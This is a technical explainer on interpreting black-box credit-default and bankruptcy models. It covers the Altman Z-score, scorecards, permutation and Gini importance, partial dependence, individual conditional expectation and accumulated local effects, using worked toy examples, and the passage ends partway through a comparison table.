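# Explaining black-box bankruptcy and credit-default models: variable importance, partial dependence and SHAP in regulated lending

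## Default models and who needs reasons from them

A default model estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay a debt within a stated period. A bankruptcy model estimates the chance that a company will go bankrupt. Banks, card issuers and bond investors use these models to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what price. For decades most were short formulas, and anyone who had the formula could see why a borrower had scored badly. Many newer models add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees or use a neural network because these methods often predict default better, but nobody can tell from their parameters why a borrower scored badly.

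Lenders and researchers apply a second method to a trained default model to find out which variables drive its predictions. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. The best-known methods are permutation importance, partial dependence plots and, above all, SHAP. Their accuracy matters in practice because a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons, and EU and UK law have their own requirements.

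### From a borrower's record to a decision

Consumer default models use data from the applicant's credit file. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that the US nonprofit drew up with Citibank, JP Morgan Chase and other lenders, lists the usual inputs: whether the applicant has paid on time, how much of their available credit they already use (utilisation), how long their accounts have been open, what mix of accounts they have, and how many new ones they have recently sought or opened. Models for companies mostly use financial ratios, such as profit over total assets.

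Developers fit the model to past borrowers whose outcomes they know. The model produces a probability of default (PD) or a score that ranks applicants by risk. Unlike a high PD, a high score can mean low risk, as it does on the 300-to-850 scale of FICO and VantageScore, the big US consumer scores. The ranking of borrowers is more stable than the default rate at each score, because borrowers with the same score default more often in a recession. FinRegLab notes that predicting actual loss rates therefore takes further data and calculation, and that lenders may adjust their minimum scores to keep losses steady.

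The lender chooses a cut-off to turn the number into a decision. In one of FinRegLab's examples, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects those below 600 and looks more closely at those in between. Lenders can also use the score to set the interest rate (6% on a mortgage for a borrower with 760, 6.7% for one with 660) or the size of a credit line. Some lenders add flat rules, such as refusing anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years. A refusal can therefore result from the model, the cut-off or a rule applied independently of the model, and a tool that explains only the PD does not explain the cut-off or the rule.

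### Formulas with readable weights

Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, published the best-known bankruptcy formula in 1968. Altman (2002), in *Corporate Distress Prediction Models in a Turbulent Economic and Basel II Environment*, writes this Z-score as

Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅

Here X₁ is working capital over total assets, X₂ is retained earnings over total assets, X₃ is earnings before interest and taxes over total assets, X₄ is the market value of equity over the book value of liabilities, and X₅ is sales over total assets. A low Z indicates distress. Altman derived the weights using discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that best separates two groups. His groups were 33 US manufacturers that had filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965 and 33 surviving manufacturers of similar size in similar industries.

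A hypothetical firm with ratios of 0.10, 0.20, 0.08, 0.90 and 1.20 has terms of 0.12, 0.28, 0.26, 0.54 and 1.20, which add up to a Z of 2.40. In Altman's original sample, every firm below 1.81 had gone bankrupt and every firm above 2.99 had survived; 2.675 was the single cut-off with the fewest errors. The hypothetical firm is therefore in the grey zone and below the 2.675 cut-off, on the side that predicts bankruptcy. An analyst can also see what would change the score. For example, extra earnings worth a tenth of total assets would add 0.33 to any firm's Z.

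Even so, the formula's weights do not by themselves explain why a firm scores badly. Half of the invented firm's score comes from sales, yet average sales ratios did not differ significantly between bankrupt and healthy firms. To explain this firm's bad score, one has to compare its terms with those of another firm or group, and the weights do not determine which comparison to use.

In later samples of failed firms, the Z-score with a 2.675 cut-off identified between 82% and 94% of failures using accounts from the last reporting period before failure, and 68% to 75% using accounts from a year earlier. Those samples included only firms that failed, so they cannot be used to measure false alarms, and by 2002 as many as a quarter of all firms scored below 1.81.

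Z also has to be converted into a probability of default (PD), which Altman does through bond ratings. Bonds rated single-B had an average Z of 1.67 in the late 1990s, and the one-year default rate for B-rated bonds is 5% to 6% in the rating agencies' records. Altman's own first-year rate, measured from the date a bond is issued, is 2.45%. The same score can therefore correspond to two quite different PDs, depending on which bonds are used for the estimate.

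Consumer lenders mostly settled on logistic regression, which produces a PD directly. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), it had become the industry default by the 1990s, and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending since. Logistic regression adds the effects of its variables in log-odds, the natural logarithm of PD / (1 − PD). A PD of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a PD of 20%, or odds of one to four, has log-odds of about −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the model can add any number of effects and still produce a PD between 0% and 100%.

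Lenders usually present such a model as a scorecard, a table of points for each characteristic that a clerk or computer adds up. The points are often based on a quantity called weight of evidence. If 30% of past defaulters but only 10% of non-defaulters fell into the top band of utilisation, that band's weight of evidence is the logarithm of 30/10, about 1.1. The regression multiplies this by a coefficient to get the band's contribution to the score.

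This makes each contribution easy to read, but it ignores the rest of the borrower's file. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov's *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), utilisation of 85% gets the same value in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. Most credit analysts would want to treat those two people differently. In the conversion to points, sorting regression effects into bins also discards information and lowers accuracy, as *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) notes.

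### Tree ensembles and neural networks

A decision tree can apply different rules to different applicants. It sorts them by a series of if-then splits and attaches a prediction to each end point, or leaf. In an example from FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, the first split is whether the loan is under $100,000. For the smaller loans, having fewer than five credit cards means low risk, while for the larger ones the cutoff is three. An applicant with four cards is therefore low risk for a small loan and high risk for a large one. A reader can still follow this tree in a few seconds.

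A tree ensemble combines many decision trees. A random forest grows its trees separately and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting grows them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their predictions. XGBoost, a popular open-source program for boosting, can generate thousands of trees. Credit utilisation may appear in several hundred of them, at different thresholds and below different earlier splits. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) observes that it is hard to tell even whether an increase in a given variable would make a client look more or less likely to default.

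Neural networks are also hard to interpret, but for a different reason. Each node in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed curve. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, until a last node produces the PD. With a single layer, this is logistic regression. With more layers, the nodes in between compute latent features, which don't appear in the credit file. FinRegLab describes a hypothetical network whose three most important latent features each depend on total debt, number of cards and credit score. A lender could inspect every weight in that network, but no single weight would give the effect of total debt on the PD.

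The name "black box" is slightly misleading, because a bank that owns such a model can print every split and weight and compute the probability of default (PD) for any applicant, real or invented. But the bank lacks a description of the model's behaviour short enough for a person to hold in mind. Post-hoc tools rely on the bank's ability to query the model at will, and most of them work by changing inputs and observing how the PD changes.

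Developers can also limit a model's complexity from the start by using shallower trees, fewer layers or fewer variables. According to FinRegLab, most lenders combine some limits like these with post-hoc tools.

### Rare defaults, overlapping variables, interactions

Three features of credit data make these models harder to explain.

Defaults are rare. FinRegLab reports that fewer than 10% of borrowers worldwide fall behind on their loans, and most banks aim for much less. If 5 borrowers in 100 default, a useless model that predicts repayment for everyone is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore tend to measure how well a model ranks people, most often by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because defaults are rare, any small group of applicants also includes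 few defaulters, so the model has little evidence to learn from about that group. It has even less because a lender sees repayment only on loans it made. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the default rate was 8.7% among all applicants but 3.3% among the 69% whom an earlier policy had approved.

The variables in default models are strongly correlated. People who run up large balances often also start to miss payments, so utilisation and payment history move together. Some inputs are close to duplicates. FinRegLab, for example, describes a dataset with four versions of "largest credit limit", which differ in the type of card and in whether they count accounts where the consumer is only an authorised user. When two variables carry much the same information, a model can use either, so the importance assigned to each is partly arbitrary.

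The Z-score is a simple formula that shows how a ratio's weight and contribution depend on the other ratios in the model. Altman (2000), in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, started from 22 candidate ratios and expected some of them to be highly correlated. The sales ratio would not have made the final five on its own statistical significance, but it ranked second in contribution once the other four were present. When Altman re-estimated the formula for private firms, using the book value of equity instead of the market value, the weight on working capital fell from 1.2 to about 0.7, although the working capital ratio itself had not changed.

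Variables interact, so the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of another. In an example from FinRegLab, a recent missed payment on a card the customer hardly uses may signal much less risk than one on a card in constant use. An interaction can even reverse the direction of an effect. In the population that Sudjianto and Burakov simulated, higher utilisation raises risk for anyone with a long credit history. For people whose oldest account is less than about three years old and who have no serious delinquency, it lowers risk as long as utilisation is low. They built in this reversal deliberately, so it isn't evidence about real borrowers, but it shows why a single number for "the effect of utilisation" may not describe any individual borrower.

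### Global and local explanation, and who asks for which

A global explanation describes a model's behavior over a whole population, such as by ranking its most important variables. A local explanation describes one prediction, such as one applicant's probability of default. When variables interact, one that matters little across the population may account for most of one applicant's score.

Official definitions of explainability differ along similar lines. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), compares several. US regulators define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which concerns how the model works. Under the OECD's principles, people affected by an outcome should be able to understand how the system arrived at it.

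A validator is a bank employee or contractor who checks a model independently of the team that built it. Validators mostly need global explanations. They want to know whether the relationships in the model make economic sense, whether any of them is an accident of the training data, and whether a complicated model outperforms a simple one by enough to justify the added complexity. If a curve showed predicted risk falling as missed payments rose, they would go back to the developers.

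Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, want assurance that someone at the bank understands the model and can answer for it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues trace this concern to 2001, when the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" that bank staff poorly understand gives no confidence in the probabilities of default (PDs) it produces. Supervisors' concerns range from possible unlawful discrimination in individual decisions to the capital that a bank must hold against its loans.

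The refused applicant has a narrower interest. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, use the example of a customer who wonders why the interest rate on their own mortgage offer is so high. A ranking of variables across the whole portfolio is no use to that customer. A specific reason lets people catch mistakes, such as a default on a student loan they never took out, and gives them some idea of what to change before they apply again. This use of the tools requires the most accuracy, because an error that would average out over many applicants affects one person in full.

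### A model small enough to check by hand

With a real ensemble it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right, because nobody knows the right answer. A toy model gets around this. Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- u: high card utilisation
- h: short credit history
- d: recent delinquency, meaning a recent missed payment

The model computes the log-odds of default, s, and converts them to a PD:

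s = −3 + 1.5d + 2uh

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The term uh is the product of u and h, so it equals 1 only when both do. It is a simple interaction, in which high utilisation and a short history add 2 when they occur together and nothing when only one is present. One could also write the model as a boosted ensemble of two trees, one that splits on d and one that splits on u and then on h.

The lender refuses credit when the PD exceeds 20%, which is the same as s above −1.39. The eight possible applicants fall into four groups:

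| Utilisation and history | Recent delinquency | s | PD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not both u and h | No | −3.0 | 4.7% | Approve |
| Not both u and h | Yes | −1.5 | 18.2% | Approve |
| Both u and h | No | −1.0 | 26.9% | Refuse |
| Both u and h | Yes | 0.5 | 62.2% | Refuse |

The applicant whose refusal we want to explain has all three risk factors (u = h = d = 1). This gives s = −3 + 1.5 + 2 = 0.5 and a PD of about 62%. An applicant with none of the three has a PD of about 4.7%.

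The measured effect of a recent delinquency depends on the scale. It adds 1.5 to the log-odds for every applicant, but it raises PD by about 13 percentage points for an applicant who lacks the combination of high utilisation and short history, and by about 35 points for one who has it. The formula also doesn't specify how common each of the eight kinds of applicant is. A tool that averages over a population needs those shares, and its output can change with them even when the model stays the same.

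## Permutation importance and other variable rankings

The simplest global explanation of a default model is a list of its variables ranked by importance. Most software for tree ensembles can produce this list automatically. But "importance" can refer to several quantities, and on credit data they often give different top-ranked variables.

### Counting splits and adding up gains

One can rank the variables in a tree ensemble by counting the splits that use each one. This split count gives the same weight to a split at the top of a tree, which sorts every borrower, as to one near the bottom that sorts a dozen. Gain importance avoids this by adding up how much each split on a variable improved the model's fit. In random forests, the usual measure of improvement is the fall in Gini impurity, which is zero when everyone in a group had the same outcome and highest when half defaulted. Many papers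 therefore call gain importance "Gini importance".

Both rankings favour variables with many distinct values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* by simulating 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five variables, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first 1,000 runs no variable was related to the outcome, so all five should have scored the same, but standard forests split more often on the variables with more categories, and Gini importance favoured those variables even more strongly. When they then made the two-category variable informative, with a 30% chance of the outcome in one category and 70% in the other, Gini importance still failed to identify it.

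Gini importance is biased toward variables with many possible cuts because the training program tries every cut on each variable and keeps the best one. The more cuts a variable has, the more likely it is that one will look good by luck. A variable with two categories has one possible cut, one with four unordered categories has seven, and one with twenty has more than half a million. In a bankruptcy model, a flag for limited liability has one possible cut, while debt over total assets has almost as many as there are firms. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter to a journal's editor, advises against suggesting Gini importance to applied researchers at all. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer a correction that removes the bias and takes little extra computing time.

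### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when it loses the information in one variable. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works on neural networks as well as trees. The procedure is:

1. Measure the trained model's error on borrowers with known outcomes, preferably ones outside its training data.
2. Shuffle one column, such as utilisation, so that each borrower gets some other borrower's value. Leave every other column alone.
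3. Run the same model on the altered data and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one. The difference is the importance of utilisation.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles and take the average, then move on to the next column.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance falls when one variable's values are shuffled across borrowers. The shuffled column contains the same values as before, but they no longer have any link to the outcome. If shuffling credit utilisation lowers a model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.74, utilisation has an importance of 0.06 in AUC.

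Permutation importance comes from Leo Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the cases, and Breiman tested each tree on the cases left out of its sample, so he didn't need a separate test set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any model. They pair each borrower's value for a variable with every other borrower's remaining data, which removes the randomness of a single shuffle. They then divide the model's error on these recombined cases by its original error. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means that its error doubles.

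Permutation importance did better than Gini importance in simulations by Strobl and colleagues. Its average for uninformative variables was close to zero, however many categories they had, but the scores of variables with many categories varied a lot between runs. When the informative variable changed the chance of the outcome only from 45% to 55%, a standard forest ranked it first in only 19% of runs, no better than picking one of the five variables at random. With the strongest effect, it ranked first in 93% of runs. Strobl and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several random seeds before interpreting any score.

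### Two copies of the same ratio

Another way to measure a variable's importance is to train a new model without it and compare that model's error with the original's. Fisher and colleagues point out that this measures how much the training method depends on the variable to produce a good model, not how much either model relies on it. The two quantities can differ widely when variables carry overlapping information, as financial ratios do.

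Suppose a dataset contains two leverage ratios, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outcome y equals their shared value. (Real default outcomes are yes or no, but a continuous outcome makes the arithmetic shorter.) A model that predicts y = x₁ has no error. After x₁ is shuffled, the model predicts each firm's outcome from another firm's ratio. The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, or 2 × 1/12 = 1/6, so x₁ has an importance of 1/6 and x₂ has an importance of 0.

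A model that predicts the average of the two ratios also has no error. Shuffling one ratio changes its predictions by only half as much, so the squared error is a quarter as large and each ratio has an importance of 1/24. The model 2x₁ − x₂ is equally accurate on these firms.

| Model | Shuffle x₁ | Shuffle x₂ | Shuffle both in the same order | Drop either one and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
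| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

All three models make the same predictions for every real firm, yet the importance of x₁ ranges from 1/24 to 2/3. Dropping either ratio and retraining gives it an importance of zero, because the retrained model uses the other. A reader who concluded from those zeros that neither ratio matters might discard both and be left with no useful model. Shuffling the two together gives 1/6 in every row, which is a good reason to treat near-duplicates as a group.

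Breiman had already noticed the problem in a diabetes dataset. A forest using only the top-ranked variable had an error rate of 29.7%. Adding the second-ranked variable reduced the error rate to just 29.4%, because that variable carried some of the same information as the first. Adding the third-ranked variable instead reduced it to 26.4%.

Fisher and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest and highest importance that a variable has in any model of a given type that predicts about as well as the best. A lender can do without the variable if the highest value is small, but every good model of that type relies on it if the lowest is large. Computing this range is feasible for linear models, but they left it as an open problem for neural networks.

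### Impossible borrowers

The score of 2/3 in the table comes entirely from firms that cannot exist. Shuffling x₁ creates firms with two different leverage ratios, although the ratios are equal in every real firm. The same problem occurs with ordinary accounts, where liabilities over total assets and equity over total assets must add up to 1, so shuffling one of them produces impossible balance sheets.

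In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) object to permutation methods in general because, when variables are correlated, shuffling forces a model to extrapolate, that is, to make predictions for combinations of values that are rare in its training data. In their example, a model that includes both sex and pregnancy would have to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

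Hooker and Mentch used simulated data to test how correlation between variables affects their ranking. They gave five of the ten variables a true weight of 1 and the others weights from 0 to 1.5. When all ten were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked them correctly. When two of the variables with a weight of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a variable with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order.

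A smaller experiment shows why. The outcome depended on x₁ alone, and x₂ was irrelevant but closely correlated with it. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended little on x₂. There were no data in the corners where one variable is high and the other low, so each tree based its predictions there on the nearest data, which for some trees meant cases with a very different x₁. Predictions in the corners therefore changed with x₂, and because the shuffled points fell mostly there, x₂ looked important. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions in the corners varied greatly from one training run to the next.

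So the distortion needs both correlated variables and a flexible model. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model, a variable with weight β has an average importance of 2β² times its variance, whatever its correlations with other variables. With a variance of 1/12, weights of 1 and 1/2 give the 1/6 and 1/24 in the table. Credit models that combine hundreds of trees with dozens of correlated variables meet both conditions. Partial dependence plots, the subject of the next section, have the same problem.

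The usual way to avoid implausible values is conditional permutation, which shuffles a variable's values only among borrowers who are similar in their other variables. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) developed a version for random forests. When there are many variables, hardly any borrowers match, so a common shortcut is to predict a variable such as utilisation from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among borrowers, and add them back to the predictions. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the distribution of the resulting values approaches the correct one as the data grow.

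Restricting the shuffle works well in simulations. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, gives an example in which two variables are correlated at 0.8 but only one affects the outcome. Conditional permutation identifies the other as irrelevant. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) tests three ways of restricting the shuffle and reports a dramatic improvement in finding the variables that generated the data. For analysts who prefer the ordinary shuffle, *TRIP* (2025) provides a statistical test of whether extrapolation has inflated a score.

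Conditional permutation, however, requires a second model of how each variable depends on all the others, and this model can be wrong. The fast sampler in *xplainfi* handles only numeric variables and assumes that they follow a normal distribution. The alternative sampler handles the mix of numeric and categorical variables typical of credit files but takes more computing. Statistical significance is also difficult to establish because, according to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), standard t-tests are not valid for these scores.

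A deeper difficulty is that conditional permutation measures something different from ordinary permutation, namely only the information that a variable adds to the others. For two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.9, knowing one leaves 19% of the other's variance, so in a linear model conditional importance is about a fifth of ordinary importance. For the duplicate leverage ratios, conditional importance is zero for both. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) treats the choice between the two measures as a matter of degree and gives the user a threshold that moves the result towards one or the other.

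Which measure to use depends on the purpose. A lender deciding whether to stop buying a variable from a credit bureau should look at conditional or drop-and-retrain importance, since both allow for what the other variables can replace. Ordinary permutation importance would be the better guide to the damage if a faulty data feed mixed up customers' utilisation figures, because the error would be much like an ordinary shuffle and would also create borrowers with impossible combinations of values.

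### Measuring error when few borrowers default

The ranking also depends on the measure of error, and the most obvious one, the error rate, can fail badly on credit data. Suppose 5% of borrowers default, a model's PDs range from 1% to 30%, and a PD above 50% counts as a prediction of default. Shuffling a column changes the PDs, but if none rises above 50%, the error rate stays at 5%. Every variable then has an importance of zero, even if the model ranks borrowers very well. AUC avoids this problem because it depends on the order of the PDs, which shuffling changes.

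Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, compared importance based on the error rate with importance based on AUC, using simulated data with 15 informative variables and 50 useless ones. With 500 cases, of which only five belonged to the rarer class, the error-rate measure was no better than chance at telling the two kinds of variable apart, but the AUC measure could still do so. With 1,000 cases, both worked well as long as the rarer class made up at least 10%. In most loan portfolios, defaults make up less than 10%. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and a co-author retracted the error-rate measure in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables.

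However, AUC does not depend on the level of the PDs. If shuffling a variable doubled every borrower's odds of default, AUC would not change. A lender that uses PDs to set interest rates or reserves should therefore also compute importance with squared error or another measure that penalises PDs that are too high or too low.

### Choosing variables for a bankruptcy model

Researchers often use importance scores to decide which variables to keep. Ben Jabeur, Stef and Carmona tried this on small and medium-sized French firms in *Bankruptcy Prediction using the XGBoost Algorithm and Variable Importance Feature Engineering*. Their database listed 552 firms that went into liquidation in 2017, of which 190 had complete accounts for the three preceding years. It also listed 84,872 firms that did not fail, of which 1,660 had complete accounts for 2009 to 2017. Failed firms therefore make up 10% of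 the sample but only about 0.6% of the database, and the healthy firms in the sample are the 2% that had complete accounts for all nine years.

The researchers started from 57 variables, mostly financial ratios, and selected from them in four ways. One was to keep the ten variables with the highest XGBoost importance, which they describe as based on split counts or gain, not permutation. Two were stepwise methods, which pick variables for a discriminant analysis or a logistic regression by statistical tests. The fourth was partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), a technique designed for highly correlated variables. They then fitted seven kinds of model to each selection, using 80% of the firms for training and 20% for testing. These are some of the AUCs for predictions one, two and three years before failure:

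| Model | Variables selected by | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | XGBoost importance | 0.958 | 0.931 | 0.866 |
| XGBoost | Stepwise logistic regression | 0.935 | 0.929 | 0.826 |
| XGBoost | Stepwise discriminant analysis | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.827 |
| XGBoost | PLS-DA | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| Neural network | XGBoost importance | 0.957 | 0.891 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression | XGBoost importance | 0.911 | 0.925 | 0.826 |

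XGBoost with the ten variables it selected had the best AUC at every horizon, although a deep neural network tied with it at two years. Ben Jabeur and colleagues conclude that XGBoost outperforms traditional selection methods, but the evidence for the selection step is weak. None of the nine differences between XGBoost with its own variables and XGBoost with variables chosen by another method is statistically significant, and with only about 38 failed firms in the test set, a handful of firms could account for them. The comparison also omits an XGBoost model with all 57 variables, so it can't show whether selecting variables helped.

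The ten highest-ranked variables changed with the forecast horizon. One year before failure, the top four were the solvency ratio (0.117), the number of employees (0.083), the quick ratio, which compares liquid assets with short-term debts (0.077), and cash flow (0.056). The number of employees ranked first two years before failure (0.198) but was not in the top ten three years before. Only the solvency and quick ratios were in the top ten at every horizon. Total assets, another measure of firm size, entered the top ten at two years and scored higher at three. One would expect overlapping variables to exchange importance in this way, although size may really matter most two years before failure.

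None of the eight yes-or-no variables for sector and legal form ranked in the top ten at any horizon, although stepwise discriminant analysis kept two of them. They may carry little information, or the bias against variables with few values may have kept them out. Importance scores also don't show whether a variable raises or lowers predicted risk. Ben Jabeur and colleagues needed partial dependence plots to find that predicted risk rose with the number of employees.

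### Why a ranking cannot explain one refusal

Even a ranking free of these problems is an average over many borrowers, and it can describe the applicants a lender refuses poorly. Suppose that, in the small credit model from the previous section, 30% of applicants have high utilisation, 10% have a short history and 20% have a recent delinquency, all independently. Shuffling each column in turn and averaging the squared change in log-odds gives 0.72 for delinquency, 0.22 for short history and 0.17 for utilisation. Delinquency ranks first because it adds 1.5 to the log-odds of one applicant in five, while only 3 in 100 have both high utilisation and a short history.

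The lender refuses exactly those 3 in 100 applicants, whether or not they have a recent delinquency, so the top-ranked variable never changes a decision in this model. Rankings that average the size of SHAP values over applicants can mislead in the same way. If the lender cited the top-ranked variable in its refusal letters, four out of five refused applicants would be told they were refused for a recent delinquency they did not have.

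## Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Lenders and researchers plot a model's predictions against a variable's values to see the direction and shape of the variable's effect, which an importance ranking doesn't show. The two main kinds of curve are partial dependence and accumulated local effects. They can look very different when variables are correlated, as they are in most credit data.

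### Giving every borrower the same value

Partial dependence is the older method. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, defined it as the model's average prediction when every case has the same value of one variable. For utilisation, the procedure is:

1. Choose a grid of values, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
2. Set utilisation to the first grid value for every borrower in the data, and leave each borrower's other variables alone.
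3. Run the model on these altered borrowers and average its predictions.
4. Repeat for every other grid value and join the averages with a line.

As a formula, with N borrowers, a model f and cᵢ for all the other variables of borrower i, the partial dependence at value z is

(1/N) × Σᵢ f(z, cᵢ)

Friedman notes that the partial dependence curve has exactly the right shape if the variable's effect is added to the effect of the other variables or multiplies it. Otherwise, the curve is a useful summary only if the variable's effect does not depend too strongly on the other variables.

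Partial dependence is an average, so it can hide differences between applicants, as it does in the small credit model with log-odds of −3 + 1.5d + 2uh. Suppose that 30% of applicants have a short history, h (the previous section assumed 10%). Changing high utilisation, u, from 0 to 1 for everyone adds 2 to the log-odds of that 30% and nothing to anyone else's, so the partial dependence rises by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is not the effect for any individual applicant.

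The same problem is easier to see in probabilities of default (PDs). Suppose 20% of applicants in both history groups have a recent delinquency. Among applicants with a short history, high utilisation raises the average PD to 34%, and the lender, which refuses credit above 20%, refuses all of them. Utilisation makes no difference for other applicants. The average PD across both groups rises only from 7.4% to 15.4%, so the curve suggests that high utilisation would not get a typical applicant refused.

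The results also depend on the scale used for averaging. Averaging the log-odds and then converting them gives default probabilities of 6.3% and 10.9%, so analysts should label the plot with the quantity they averaged.

### One curve per borrower

One remedy is to plot the predictions before averaging them. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, call the result an individual conditional expectation plot. Each borrower has a line showing how the model's prediction changes as one variable varies and the others stay fixed. The average of the lines is the partial dependence curve. In the small model, 70% of the lines for utilisation would be flat and 30% would rise by 2.

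Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which each unit of a variable x₂ raised the outcome by 5 in half of the cases and lowered it by 5 in the other half, depending on the sign of a third variable. They then fitted a gradient boosting model and plotted its predictions against x₂, with one line per case. The lines formed an X, but their average, the partial dependence curve, was nearly flat. A reader who saw only that curve would have concluded that x₂ did not matter.

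They found the same pattern in real data from a trial of two depression treatments with 156 patients. The average curve for the choice of treatment was flat, yet for individual patients the model predicted differences of up to 3 points in either direction on a standard depression scale. When they coloured the lines by marital status, they saw that the model predicted better outcomes with therapy for most married patients and with the drug for most unmarried ones.

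Lines that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also offer a centred version, which subtracts each line's value at a chosen point (usually the variable's minimum or maximum). Centred lines that fan out indicate an interaction. *Understanding Financial Distress*, a master's thesis (Koodoruth, 2025), uses individual curves alongside SHAP to explain models that predict bankruptcy among US listed companies from the five ratios in Altman's Z-score.

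With thousands of borrowers the lines become hard to tell apart, as *VINE* (2019) points out, so analysts usually plot a sample. A more serious weakness is that only one point on each line, at the borrower's actual value of the plotted variable, represents a real borrower. Everywhere else the model is predicting for an invented person. Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking the real point on each line. In one of their simulations, x₁ and x₂ were never both positive. For cases with a positive x₂, the random forest's lines kept rising over positive values of x₁, but the marks showed that no real case lay there.

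### Replacing levels with small differences

Partial dependence, like shuffling a column, relies on invented borrowers because it changes one input without adjusting the others to match. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, therefore describes partial dependence and individual curves as best suited to independent inputs, which few credit files would have.

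An alternative is to average the predictions only over borrowers who really have the value in question, such as those with utilisation of about 80%. This conditional average needs no invented borrowers, but it mixes in the effects of other variables. If a model used only missed payments, the conditional average would still rise with utilisation, because borrowers with high utilisation tend to have missed more payments. Friedman rejected the conditional average for this reason.

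Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, found a way to keep the real borrowers without mixing in the other variables. (The journal version of 2020 has Zhu as a co-author.) The method, accumulated local effects, averages changes in predictions instead of the predictions themselves:

1. Bins: divide the variable's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of borrowers in each.
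2. Differences: for each borrower in a bin, run the model twice, once with the variable at the bin's upper edge and once at its lower edge, and subtract the second prediction from the first. Leave the borrower's other variables alone.
3. Averaging: take the mean of these differences within each bin.
4. Summing: add up the means from the lowest bin to the value of interest.
5. Centring: subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over all borrowers.

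With z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on for the bin edges and nₖ for the number of borrowers in bin k, the curve at the upper edge of bin m is

Σₖ₌₁…ₘ (1/nₖ) × Σ_{i in bin k} [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant

Step 2 subtracts two predictions for the same borrower, so the effect of missed payments cancels out. For the model that ignores utilisation, every difference is zero and the curve is correctly flat.

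Accumulated local effects also take little computation. They need two predictions per borrower regardless of the number of bins, while partial dependence needs one per borrower for every grid point.

### Two nearly equal ratios

The three curves can differ substantially even in a simple model. Suppose a model scores company risk as the product of two leverage ratios, f = x₁x₂, where both ratios are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and are almost equal in every firm.

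Partial dependence fixes x₁ and averages over the x₂ values of all firms. These values average 1/2, so the curve is x₁/2. The conditional average uses only firms that have this x₁. Their x₂ is about equal to x₁, so the curve is about x₁².

To calculate accumulated local effects, we divide x₁ into four bins of width 0.25. Moving a firm across its bin changes its score by 0.25 × x₂. In the lowest bin x₂ averages 0.125, so the mean difference is 0.031. The mean differences in the next three bins are 0.094, 0.156 and 0.219. The running totals are 0.031, 0.125, 0.281 and 0.5, which equal x₁²/2 at the upper bin edges. Centring then subtracts 1/6 from each total.

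| x₁ | Partial dependence, x₁/2 | Conditional average, x₁² | Accumulated local effects before centring, x₁²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.281 |
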